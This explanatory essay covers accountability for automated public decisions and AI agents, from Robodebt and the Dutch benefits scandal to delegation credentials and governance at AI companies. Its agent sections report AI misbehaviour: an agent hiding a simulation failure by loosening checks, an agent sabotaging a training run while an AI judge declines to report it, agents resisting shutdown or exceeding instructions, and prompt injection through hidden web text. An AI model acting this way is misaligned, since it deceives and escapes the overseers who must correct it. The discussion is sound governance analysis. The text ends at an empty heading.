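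The government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), which also reported a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. Most of that settlement was refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

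### Who answered for Robodebt

Australia held a royal commission because the government lost the May 2022 election and its successor wanted one. When the commission reported in July 2023, Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was dismayed by officials' dishonesty and by how weak the outside checks were. The ombudsman, the information commissioner, the appeals tribunal and the office that coordinates government legal services had done nothing effective to hinder the scheme. In a sealed chapter, she referred Morrison and five senior officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

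The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate, then reconsidered. On 11 March 2026 it published *Operation Myrtleford*, which found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had misled Social Services staff in 2015 by telling them that the revised proposal would not involve averaging, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had misled the ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services.

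Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. The investigators could compel witnesses to answer, but prosecutors cannot use the key admissions in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was too weak. A forum's power to compel answers thus made it somewhat harder to impose consequences. Both officials had already retired. In a separate inquiry, the Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the code of conduct, but it could penalize only those who still worked for the government.

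The two commissions disagreed about Morrison. Holmes thought he should have asked why his department had apparently changed its mind about the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that Robodebt was one of 51 proposals in his budget submission. Ministers on the committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, worked mainly from summaries, and treated a department head's signature as a guarantee. If Morrison had asked, his officials would probably have assured him that the scheme was legal. His department's failings did not make him personally dishonest, though he might have to answer for them to the cabinet.

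This is a reasonable defence against a charge of corruption, but an alarming description of cabinet government. The minister who could stop the scheme depended on the officials promoting it to tell him that it needed stopping. The technology was simple enough for him to understand. Anyone could have explained averaging to the cabinet in one sentence, and several ministers would surely have known people whose wages varied from week to week.

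### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly in the 2010s. It paid childcare benefits in advance and often demanded a whole year's money back over a small error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority selected applications for closer examination with a risk-scoring model that used Dutch nationality as an indicator. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

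In the Netherlands, unlike in Australia, officials examined the selected cases themselves, but this did not protect the parents. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why the model had given someone a high score. They also worked under a strict interpretation of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. In 2017 one of the authority's lawyers warned that it was treating parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her managers set the warning aside and parliament did not see it until 2020.

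A parliamentary committee called the result an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020 and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before an already scheduled election. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election, and he also led the next government.

| Condition | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Weak. Two departments and a cabinet committee shared the decisions. | Weak. Officials, ministers, legislators and judges all contributed. |
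| Knowledge | Failed. Lawyers' advice did not reach the cabinet. | Failed. Managers set aside an internal warning. |
| Power to intervene | Present. The department paused the system in 2017. | Present. The authority could have changed its practice. |
| A forum that can question | Failed at first. An official misled the ombudsman. | Failed at first. Courts accepted the strict rule and parliament lacked key documents. |
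| Consequences | Late, and slight for individuals. | Late, and mostly collective. |

People in both governments had the power to stop the harm throughout, but they lacked the necessary knowledge or did not want it. The outside bodies that should have made them face the facts accepted what they were told, so more ways to halt the systems would not have helped much.

Public accountability eventually brought refunds and compensation, but money could not repair all the harm. The Dutch government offered affected parents at least €30,000 each, though officials were still assessing many families' full losses years later. Canberra Daily reports that Robodebt was linked to a number of suicides, and some Dutch children grew up in care after their families got into difficulty. The resignation in 2021 and the election defeat in 2022 came years after officials had designed the rules, so they gave those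 officials little warning.

Constantino describes another Dutch system, SyRI, which combined data on work, tax, housing and benefits to identify people at risk of committing fraud. A court found it unlawful in 2020, partly because the government would not reveal how it worked. That secrecy gave the judges a reason to rule against the state without waiting for a scandal.

### The case for automation

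These failures are a poor argument for returning to officials with wide discretion. The official who gave girls smaller grants may never have had to write down his reason, and a girl who suspected prejudice could have proved it only by comparing her grant with other people's. Software applies the same rule to everyone. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too much. A half-automated office may therefore be worse than either a traditional or a fully automated one.

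A fixed rule is also easier to inspect and correct than thousands of private judgements. If the Australian government had published its averaging rule in 2015, any welfare lawyer could have compared it with the law. Once the government accepted that the rule was unlawful, it could cancel every debt based on it. Nobody could have found and reversed four years of prejudiced decisions by individual officials in the same way.

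Uniform treatment can also be unjust. When the Netherlands automated speeding fines in 1990, drivers could no longer get a fine reduced by proving that a traffic sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses and a right to have a member of staff consider one's individual circumstances. They also want parliament to review how officials plan to translate a law into software, and agencies to put their decision trees online, which would make the designers defend their choices in public.

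The Robodebt royal commission similarly recommended that independent experts examine automated rules and that a body audit them. Australia has since tightened the legal checks on budget proposals, but in March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney still called for stronger regulation of automated decisions (*NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

Automation is easiest to justify where a law sets clear conditions and an agency handles thousands of similar claims. Using a language model is harder to justify, because it has no decision tree to publish and may treat two similar claimants differently.

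### AI agents in public offices

Governments are beginning to use systems that do more than apply a fixed rule. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) argues that officials may keep reviewing decisions after the real discretion has moved into the system's design. Santoro imagines a city that lets one system coordinate its traffic, electricity, policing and repairs, and set its own intermediate goals. The system sends more police to areas with more recorded crime, the police record more crime there, and the system sends still more police. Each decision looks sensible to the official who approves it, but someone has already decided what the system should optimise and how to weigh efficiency against equality.

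Santoro's city is invented, and his real examples, such as traffic signals and a risk score for child-welfare cases, are far less autonomous. But Robodebt supports his argument. A clerk who checked whether the system had divided a salary correctly would have approved most of the unlawful debts, because the mistake was dividing the salary at all.

Uncertainty about who is accountable can arise higher up the chain, among officials. The US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk informally led in 2025, planned to use an AI tool to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders complain in *AI in Government* (Schneier on Security) that for months it was not even clear who was in charge of DOGE or accountable for it. They still think a different administration could use AI well, for instance to do a first review of disability claims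 and shorten the wait for benefits. They want agencies to disclose each use in detail, as Canada requires, and independent inspectors to enforce the rules.

### Suspension and procurement

An agency must decide in advance who may suspend a system for everyone it affects. Santoro recommends automatic pauses when results fall outside an expected range, but he does not name the official who should decide in other cases. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation using a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think that it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget in April 2025 required federal agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacked minimum safeguards. It also let an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard, although the same officer was supposed to promote the use of AI.

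It would be better if the manager who runs the service could pause it immediately, but someone who gains nothing from its savings decided whether to restart it. The restart decision matters because Human Services paused Robodebt but used the time to improve how recipients experienced the system, without resolving whether averaging was legal. An independent lawyer with a veto over the restart might have ended the scheme more than two years earlier.

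Pausing an automated system must not do more harm than the fault that prompted the pause. If a city switches off its whole benefits system, people who need the money will go without. The city should be able to stop new cuts and debts while it continues to pay everyone the previous amount.

An agency that rents an automated system can control it only as far as the contract allows. Santoro calls procurement a "critical enforcement point" and wants suppliers to demonstrate their safeguards before they win a contract. The contract should let the agency suspend the system without a penalty and return to an earlier version. It should also require the supplier to announce every significant change in time for the agency to test it, since an update to a model can alter thousands of decisions even when no official has changed the policy. The agency also needs logs that it can read without the supplier's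 help, and permission to give them to courts, auditors and parliamentary committees. Otherwise a minister may be unable to explain a decision to parliament because the explanation is a trade secret. The supplier should name an employee who knows the design and will answer a committee's questions.

Constantino holds that accountable AI depends on both developers and the organisations that use their systems, which supports terms like these. A small city may be unable to get a large AI company to accept them, but a national parliament could require them in every public contract. Even then, the supplier would be accountable under the contract only for what it had promised. The minister would still have to explain why the government chose the system and what goals the government gave the designers.

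## Delegation to and among AI agents

An AI system that a government or company rents may pass work to other AI systems, and the rental contract may not mention them. As with a human delegate, the principal gives an AI agent limited authority, but much of what keeps a human within those limits is weaker or missing for an AI agent.

An agent can act faster than an overseer can react, and many copies of it can run at once. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, point out that agents built on the same model can share its weaknesses, but each copy can have its own instructions and tools. One copy's good record therefore does not guarantee that another will behave well.

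An agent can also delegate work by calling copies of itself or programming a new agent for part of the task. A human contractor who did this would usually leave a record, such as a contract or an invoice. In 2024, Chan and colleagues knew of no method for detecting when an agent had created a sub-agent. Stopping the first agent may also leave its sub-agents running.

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) attributes part of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers since Kant have used it for a being that can give itself moral laws. A company that blames a deleted database on its agent's "autonomous behaviour" uses the philosophers' meaning to excuse itself, although its own staff decided to let the agent delete databases.

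### Accountability asymmetry

Human delegates usually have something to lose. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, builds an argument on this. He works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, and he imagines an agent whose task is to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could make the simulation finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the diagnostic that reveals the problem. Either change would complete the task and hide evidence that the physics was wrong. A scientist could do the same, but she would know that it might damage her career. DeBardeleben's argument runs as follows:

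1. Institutions can delegate to unreliable people partly because people know, before they act, that misusing their authority may cost them their job, their reputation or their freedom.
2. An AI agent has none of these. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, but it has no personal future for these measures to threaten.
3. Sanctions for its mistakes therefore fall on the people and organisations around it, and do not deter the agent when it chooses what to do.
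4. Something else has to stop a bad action before it happens.

The argument does not depend on people being more reliable than machines, or on agents being unable to predict consequences. An agent may correctly predict that a looser tolerance will hide a fault and still choose it if its task rewards finishing.

An obvious reply is that training can replace deterrence. Penalising concealment during training affects what an agent does later, much as fear of dismissal affects an employee. DeBardeleben accepts that training makes agents behave much better. He compares it to a moral upbringing, which societies value but do not rely on alone, and notes that a system may learn something other than what its developers intended.

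The reply is stronger than he allows in one respect. A customer cares whether an agent does the job properly, not whether it fears for its future, and people with careers to lose still cheat when they expect to get away with it. But the threat of dismissal also applies to misconduct that nobody has thought of yet, because employees can work out what their employer would punish. Developers have to hope that training carries over to such cases, and it does not always, as the agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026 showed.

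Another reply is that the company's incentives are enough. Nobody tries to hold an autopilot accountable, because the manufacturer and the airline answer for it and so have reason to make it safe. DeBardeleben calls this partly right and says his own argument depends on it. But he insists that liability must lead to controls that work before the agent acts, such as narrow permissions and independent approval, because otherwise the company only pays afterwards.

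This qualifies the reply more than it refutes it, since a company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes will want such controls. The asymmetry matters most when the company doesn't expect to pay, for instance because the victims will never trace the loss to it. But even a careful company loses one source of deterrence when an AI agent replaces a human travel agent, because only the company then has something to lose if a customer's money is mishandled.

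Developers could try to give agents a stake of their own. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest reputation records and a financial bond that an agent would forfeit for bad work. DeBardeleben warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects. A bond avoids this danger if the money belongs to the agent's owner, but then the owner again has the incentive rather than the agent.

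DeBardeleben recommends that the process proposing an action never be its only reviewer. One model might propose a change to the simulation, and another with different information would criticise it. Ordinary software would hold sensitive changes for further approval, and an auditor would later look for a pattern across many decisions. A second model does not guarantee an independent check, however. He describes simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

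### One booking through three agents

Suppose a violinist in Lyon asks the AI assistant on her phone to book a trip to Vienna for an audition on 14 May. She wants the trip to cost at most €400 and be fully refundable, because the orchestra may cancel. The assistant asks a travel company's booking agent to find a trip, and the booking agent asks a payment company's agent to charge her card.

| Handover | Authority that passes on | What the handover loses | Who could object |
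|---|---|---|---|
| Violinist to assistant | To see her calendar and spend up to €400 on a refundable trip | Her reason for wanting a refund, which she does not mention | The violinist, if the assistant repeats her limits to her before it acts |
| Assistant to booking agent | To choose and reserve a trip within her limits | The refund: the assistant asks for a "flexible" fare, which at this company allows only a change of date | The assistant, if it reads the fare conditions; the booking agent, if it asks what "flexible" should mean |
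| Booking agent to payment agent | To charge €389 to her card | Every condition except the price | The payment agent or her bank, but only if the price looks wrong, and €389 is under her limit |

The orchestra cancels the audition, and the travel company refuses a refund. The travel company's staff can say that the booking agent supplied the flexible fare the assistant requested. The assistant's developer can say that the booking agent should have explained the term, and the payment company can say that it charged the correct amount. This is the problem of many hands again, but here most of the actors are software, and the violinist saw none of the exchanges between them.

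Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For an AI agent, this zone generally includes any request that its safety training does not block. A small misunderstanding can therefore pass through many agents in a long chain, because no single request looks harmful. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and question a request when its context makes it ambiguous, even if it seems safe.

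The risk of losing a user's limits can grow with each handover between agents. Suppose, for illustration, that each handover preserves the limits with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and that no later agent repairs an earlier mistake. The probability that the limits are still intact is 0.95³, or about 0.86, after three handovers and 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, after ten. For that probability to be 0.95 after ten handovers, each handover would have to preserve the limits about 99.5 per cent of the time.

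In practice, errors may well be correlated, because many agents use the same few models and will misread the same phrases. In the extreme case, either all ten agents understand a request or all ten misunderstand it. The limits would then reach the last agent intact 95 per cent of the time, since the later handovers add no risk.

That is better than 60 per cent, but the remaining failures are harder to catch. A reviewer that independently missed one error in twenty would reduce failures from 5 per cent of requests to 0.25 per cent, but a reviewer built on the same model might miss them all. The same misreading could also affect thousands of customers on the same day, which is why Tomašev and colleagues warn against relying on a small number of models.

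Errors also pass down the chain, because an agent cannot restore a condition it never received. Sending the violinist's original limits with every request, in a form no agent could alter, would help each agent check its task against her words instead of another agent's paraphrase.

### Credentials that tie an agent to a person

Agents often simply impersonate their users, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), for instance by working through a web browser. The travel company then cannot tell whether the violinist or her assistant chose the fare. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a credential that would make the difference visible:

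1. The violinist logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which confirms who she is.
2. She registers her assistant, which receives its own digital identity. This can include a description of what the assistant can and cannot do.
3. She signs a delegation token, a digital document that refers to both identities. It states what the assistant may do, when the permission expires and how a service can check whether she has revoked it.
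4. The travel company verifies the two identities and the token before it acts on the assistant's request.

The scheme extends OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol that lets people give one online service access to their data at another. A person might use it to let a calendar read her flight bookings. The violinist's token could allow a single purchase of up to €400 before midnight. If the orchestra cancelled that afternoon, she could revoke the token and the travel company would refuse the purchase.

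South and colleagues think instructions in ordinary language are too imprecise to be the only safeguard. They propose that an AI system translate the instructions into strict rules, which the user approves and conventional software enforces. A spending limit would then hold even if hidden text on a website tricked the agent, though the agent could still waste €400 on the wrong trip within that limit.

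When one agent delegates to another, South and colleagues want the receiving agent to reply with exactly how it interprets the permissions, so that the user or the first agent can approve that interpretation. The booking agent would have replied that the fare allowed a change of date but no refund, and either the assistant or the violinist could have objected before paying.

For longer chains, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, would require systems to check every link and would prevent any agent from passing on more authority than it had. Tomašev and colleagues would go further and give each agent only the permissions its part of the task requires, so the payment agent could charge one sum to one card but could not open the violinist's calendar. They would also cancel permissions along the whole chain if an agent behaved suspiciously.

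Narrow permissions limit the damage, but they do not preserve the meaning of a request. Even if the payment agent had been permitted to make only this one payment, it would still have paid for the wrong fare. The limits also depend on the services that receive them, since a travel company's software may have no way to represent "refundable" or may ignore it. Privacy is also at risk, because the identity provider could track the violinist's agents across services.

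### Identifiers and activity logs

A delegation token shows who authorised an agent, but investigators also need to know which agent acted. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an identifier for each running copy of an agent. The paper compares the link between an agent and a legal person to a number plate, which connects a car to a registered driver. Ordinary OAuth tokens each work with only one service, so they cannot connect an agent's actions at an airline with its actions at a hotel, or connect sub-agents to the agent that created them.

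A trusted intermediary could keep the person's name from the public and disclose it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. But thieves could steal identifiers, and attackers could use them to find valuable targets.

An identifier could also carry certificates about an agent's safety, but these are only as reliable as their issuer. Chan and colleagues recall that TrustARC, then called TRUSTe, often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

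Activity logs record what the identified agent did. The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues explains why one company's log may not be enough. The company that runs an agent can generally see all its outputs, but an outside service sees only the requests that reach it. In the violinist's case, three companies would each hold a partial record. The assistant's log would show that she asked for a refundable trip, but the payment company's would show only a price.

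*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends logging the whole chain, including the messages at each handover and any intermediate results. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires this of companies that follow it. The paper also advises companies to assign accountability to particular roles in advance, so that an investigation does not depend on finding one decisive actor. The travel company might make the manager of its booking system answerable for how the system interprets fare conditions. The violinist would then have someone to complain to even if the logs were inconclusive.

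### Liability firebreaks

Under ordinary contracts, each party is liable to the party that hired it. If the payment company makes a mistake, the violinist claims compensation from the company she dealt with, which claims from its own supplier, and so on down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues would support this arrangement with signed reports. Because the user cannot inspect a supplier's supplier, each agent would check the work of the agent it had hired and pass on proof of the check.

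A very long delegation chain could still leave nobody answerable. One proposed safeguard is the "liability firebreak", a point set by contract at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. A permanent record would show who delegated what to whom.

Suppose there were a firebreak just before the payment. The travel company could accept liability for the €389, and would then owe the violinist a refund whichever agent had misunderstood the word "flexible". Or its agent could stop and ask her to approve the fare. The first option would need a company behind it, because software with no money could not pay the refund.

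The proposal's weakness is that asking costs the company much less than insuring. If firms could always choose, many would ask the user for approval at every firebreak and treat her click as consent. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests grant them without reading. The firebreak would then turn the violinist into a moral crumple zone, a danger that Tomašev and colleagues themselves recognise. Regulators could prevent this by requiring companies to accept liability for routine purchases and to ask only about unusual or irreversible ones.

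### Working out who caused the harm

If the violinist's loss did reach a court, the judge would need to know which agents had caused it. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a system for answering this kind of question. Every agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. The system seals the messages in batches, so that anybody can later detect a forged or missing entry. After something goes wrong, it proceeds in five steps:

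1. It traces the messages that led to the harmful outcome.
2. It discards commands that never took effect, such as an order for a second ticket that the airline rejected.
3. It tests whether the harm would have happened without each remaining command. It also tests commands that an agent should have sent but did not.
4. It reruns the incident to confirm each cause it has found.
5. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent contributed to the harm and also broke a duty that somebody had registered for it.

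The grade of responsibility in step 3 is 1/(*c* + *w*), where *c* is the number of messages that must change together to prevent the harm and *w* is the number of other messages that the test has to hold fixed. If two agents both cancel the violinist's hotel, and either cancellation would have been enough, both messages must change, so each agent gets a grade of ½.

With the lost refund, by contrast, either agent could have prevented the loss, the assistant by making a correct request and the payment agent by checking the fare conditions, if that was its duty. Each therefore gets a grade of 1. The grades measure how much each agent's conduct mattered and need not add up to 1, so Audita avoids the assumption that shares of responsibility must total 100 per cent, which underlies Tibebu and Shemtaga's impossibility theorem.

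Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems, some with deliberately planted faults. They measured how far each method's grades of responsibility were from the correct ones. The version of Audita that could work without an answer key had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the best rival method and 0.589 for a language model that read the log and judged who was to blame. In 138 of the 145 failures, the agent that combined the answers shared responsibility with an agent that had got its answer wrong, so a method that blames only one agent would miss that responsibility was shared.

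Audita was also tested on simulated factory accidents based on public records of 42 real robot accidents, and it gave the correct grades every time. In 300 accidents with no culprit, it blamed nobody, while language-model judges always named someone even though their instructions allowed the answer "none". Forged entries did not change Audita's verdict, but the same forgeries in an unsigned log caused an innocent party to be blamed in all 450 trials.

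Du and Chen defined the correct grades with the same theory of causation that Audita uses, so these results are less impressive than they look. They also tried a reduced version of Audita on 184 logs from an existing benchmark, which they could not rerun. It named the responsible agent in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 41 to 51 per cent for the language-model judges. Many commercial agents use models that can give different outputs for the same input, and for these Audita can offer only statistical evidence. It also cannot detect influence outside the recorded messages, and Du and Chen have not yet tested it on physical robots or on systems in commercial use.

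The verdict depends heavily on the registered duties. When Du and Chen changed the duties but kept the facts the same, 69.8 per cent of the verdicts on culpability changed. A company that wrote the duties for its own agents could therefore decide much of the result before any accident. If the payment agent had no registered duty to check fare conditions, Audita would not classify it as culpable for failing to check them. Du and Chen intend the verdict as evidence for courts and insurers, which would also need to ask who wrote the duties and whether they were reasonable.

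### What exists, and what a signature proves

Most of these mechanisms are still proposals. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0 is designed for a person who consents in real time and for a single connection from one application to one service. Unless it is changed, companies have to either let an agent reuse its user's token or give the agent a key with very broad access. Existing standards allow a token to name both the user and the agent, so the agent doesn't have to impersonate the user, but they do not record a whole chain of delegation.

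| Mechanism | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Permission for one application to use an account at one service | In wide use through OAuth 2.0 |
| Token that names both user and agent | Possible with existing standards, though agents often impersonate users instead |
| Credential that proves a whole chain of delegation | Proposed; no format is in wide use |
| Identifier for each running agent, recognised across companies | Proposed |
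| Log of the whole chain | Mandatory for companies that follow AIUC-1 |
| Liability firebreaks | Proposed |
| Causal attribution with Audita | Research software |

Even if companies adopted all of them, a credential would prove only that the violinist had authorised her assistant, not that she understood what she had authorised. Suppose the assistant had wrongly translated her instructions as "fare type: flexible", and she had approved that rule. Her signature would be genuine and the chain of delegation complete, so the travel company could use both as evidence against her. South and colleagues admit that users may miss such errors and that longer rules are harder to check.

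Companies could reduce this risk by asking about consequences instead of permissions. The violinist might not know what a flexible fare is, but she would understand the question "If the orchestra cancels, you will lose €389. Do you still want to buy this ticket?" The log should also keep a copy of the screen she saw when she agreed. A court could then judge whether the company gave her a fair chance to understand, without having to treat her click as proof that she understood.

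## Who can stop and who answers inside an AI company

When investigators trace an agent's act to the company that developed it, they still have to find out which people there could have prevented it and who is entitled to question them. OpenAI has had to put an unusual amount of this information in writing. It began as a nonprofit, so when it reorganised in October 2025 it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to object. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a company that can sell shares to investors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists what OpenAI promised in return.

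### From the training run to the owners

An engineer who starts a training run can normally also stop it, and she sees its logs before anyone else. Other staff test the model for dangerous abilities. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team responsible for this testing, and divided its work by subject. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team but did not dispute that separate leaders now handle cyberattacks and biological risks. Constantin was concerned that no single team had the whole picture any more, though OpenAI says its head of safety, Saachi Jain, does.

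At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for these decisions, the group makes a recommendation and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate decides. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule them, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

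| Who | What they can stop | What they learn | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The run she started | Its logs and test results | A manager, who can dismiss her |
| Safety Advisory Group | Nothing directly; it recommends | Test results and planned safeguards | The chief executive |
| Chief executive | Any run or release | What managers report to him | The company's board |
| Safety and Security Committee | Any release | What the company's board learns about safety, and what the committee asks for | The foundation's board |
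| Company's board | Any of the chief executive's decisions | What management reports | The foundation, which can replace directors |
| Foundation's board | A sale of the company or a change of mission | Reports from the company and the committee | The attorneys general and the courts |
| Investors and staff with shares | Nothing directly; they cannot appoint directors | What the company discloses | Nobody, as shareholders |

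The memorandum mentions halting releases but not halting training. The committee also has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which may well cover training, but OpenAI has not published the contract defining it. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), from a coalition that opposed the restructuring, objects that outsiders therefore cannot tell what the committee may veto. This matters because OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a power to halt only releases would have come too late to prevent the attack.

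The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings and receives whatever the company tells its board about safety. If managers keep something from the board, he won't see it either, but he can ask for more. During Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony is good evidence that the committee has real power, though the public does not know which models it delayed or why. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff.

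Another weakness is that the two boards are virtually identical, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out. Directors who sit on both would have to dismiss themselves to use the foundation's main power over the company. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition meant to reduce the overlap, which requires at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year. Ten months later, Kolter was still the only one. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee. His appointment would meet the condition if he stays off the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing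 control of AI to an acceptable level.

The attorneys general and the courts are the only forums in the table outside OpenAI. Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and the foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission. He has no such right to notice before OpenAI trains or releases a dangerous model.

### Dismissing a chief executive

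On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board, which was then only the nonprofit's board, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

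The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman had formal control but depended on people they could not command. They gave the staff almost no explanation, and no outside body could require one. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that a law firm's review had found that the directors acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. A board that dismissed him today would have a clearer mission and would have to explain itself to two attorneys general, but the staff could still threaten to leave.

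Anthropic's founders tried to solve this problem with a Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The company must notify them before taking certain actions that could significantly change it. The trustees can replace directors who ignore safety, but unlike OpenAI's committee, they cannot halt a release themselves. They also choose their own successors. The trust protects the board from ordinary pressure to make money, but a very large majority of shareholders could remove that protection by changing the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The company and some large shareholders can enforce those terms in court, but the public has no such right.

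Nobody can dismiss Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, against his will. He owns a minority of the company, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, and Meta warns investors in its annual reports that he controls a majority of the votes and therefore the election of directors. If the board tried to remove him, he could replace the directors. One advantage of this concentrated control is that it is clear who is responsible for Meta's AI. Shareholders can sue him if he breaches his duties to the company, but he does not owe those duties to people whom its models might harm.

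### How a test result becomes a decision

Companies use a safety framework to decide when a model is too dangerous to train or release. The framework describes a harm, such as an attack on a power grid, and sets a threshold, the level of ability at which a model could make that harm much more likely. Staff test the model, judge whether it has crossed the threshold, and choose safeguards. Someone then approves or refuses the next step.

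A test score alone seldom settles whether a model has crossed a company's threshold. Suppose the threshold is half of all hacking tasks of a certain difficulty, and a model completes 22 out of 50, or 44 per cent. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be between 30 and 58 per cent, so the testers cannot rule out that it has crossed the threshold. If it completed 220 out of 500, the range would narrow to between 40 and 48 per cent, and they could rule it out. But writing 450 more tasks takes time, and better tools might raise the model's score anyway. Somebody has to decide whether to wait for more testing, and in most companies that person also wants to release the model.

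OpenAI's framework has two main capability levels. A "High" model needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. OpenAI planned to specify the safeguards for critical models before it had such a model. But the coalition Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as critical in cyber operations in September 2026 without having updated the framework since April 2025. Engineers therefore had to devise the safeguards while the model was in development. The coalition also objects to a second, narrower document that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI risks penalties in California if it violates the narrower document, so it has less legal reason to keep the stricter promises that appear only in the older one.

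The company can also change the rules. The memorandum requires OpenAI to tell California's attorney general about material changes to the safety committee's authority, but not about changes to the thresholds the committee must consider. Under the Anthropic policy in force from 2024, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust.

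This procedure did not prevent Anthropic from giving up its best-known promise, made in 2023, to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. The company dropped the pledge in a complete rewrite of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It instead promised plans for improving safety and regular Risk Reports, some of which outsiders would review. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

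Anthropic is right that a pause by one company among several may achieve little. But if every developer followed its new rule, only the leader would ever pause, and only when it was comfortably ahead. Nobody would stop in a close race, when haste is most dangerous. Each company would also decide for itself how far ahead it was. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception that lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones.

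The reports do give outsiders more to examine. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic explained more about its conduct than before, but it gave up the action that a bad answer was supposed to trigger.

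### The pauses of 2026

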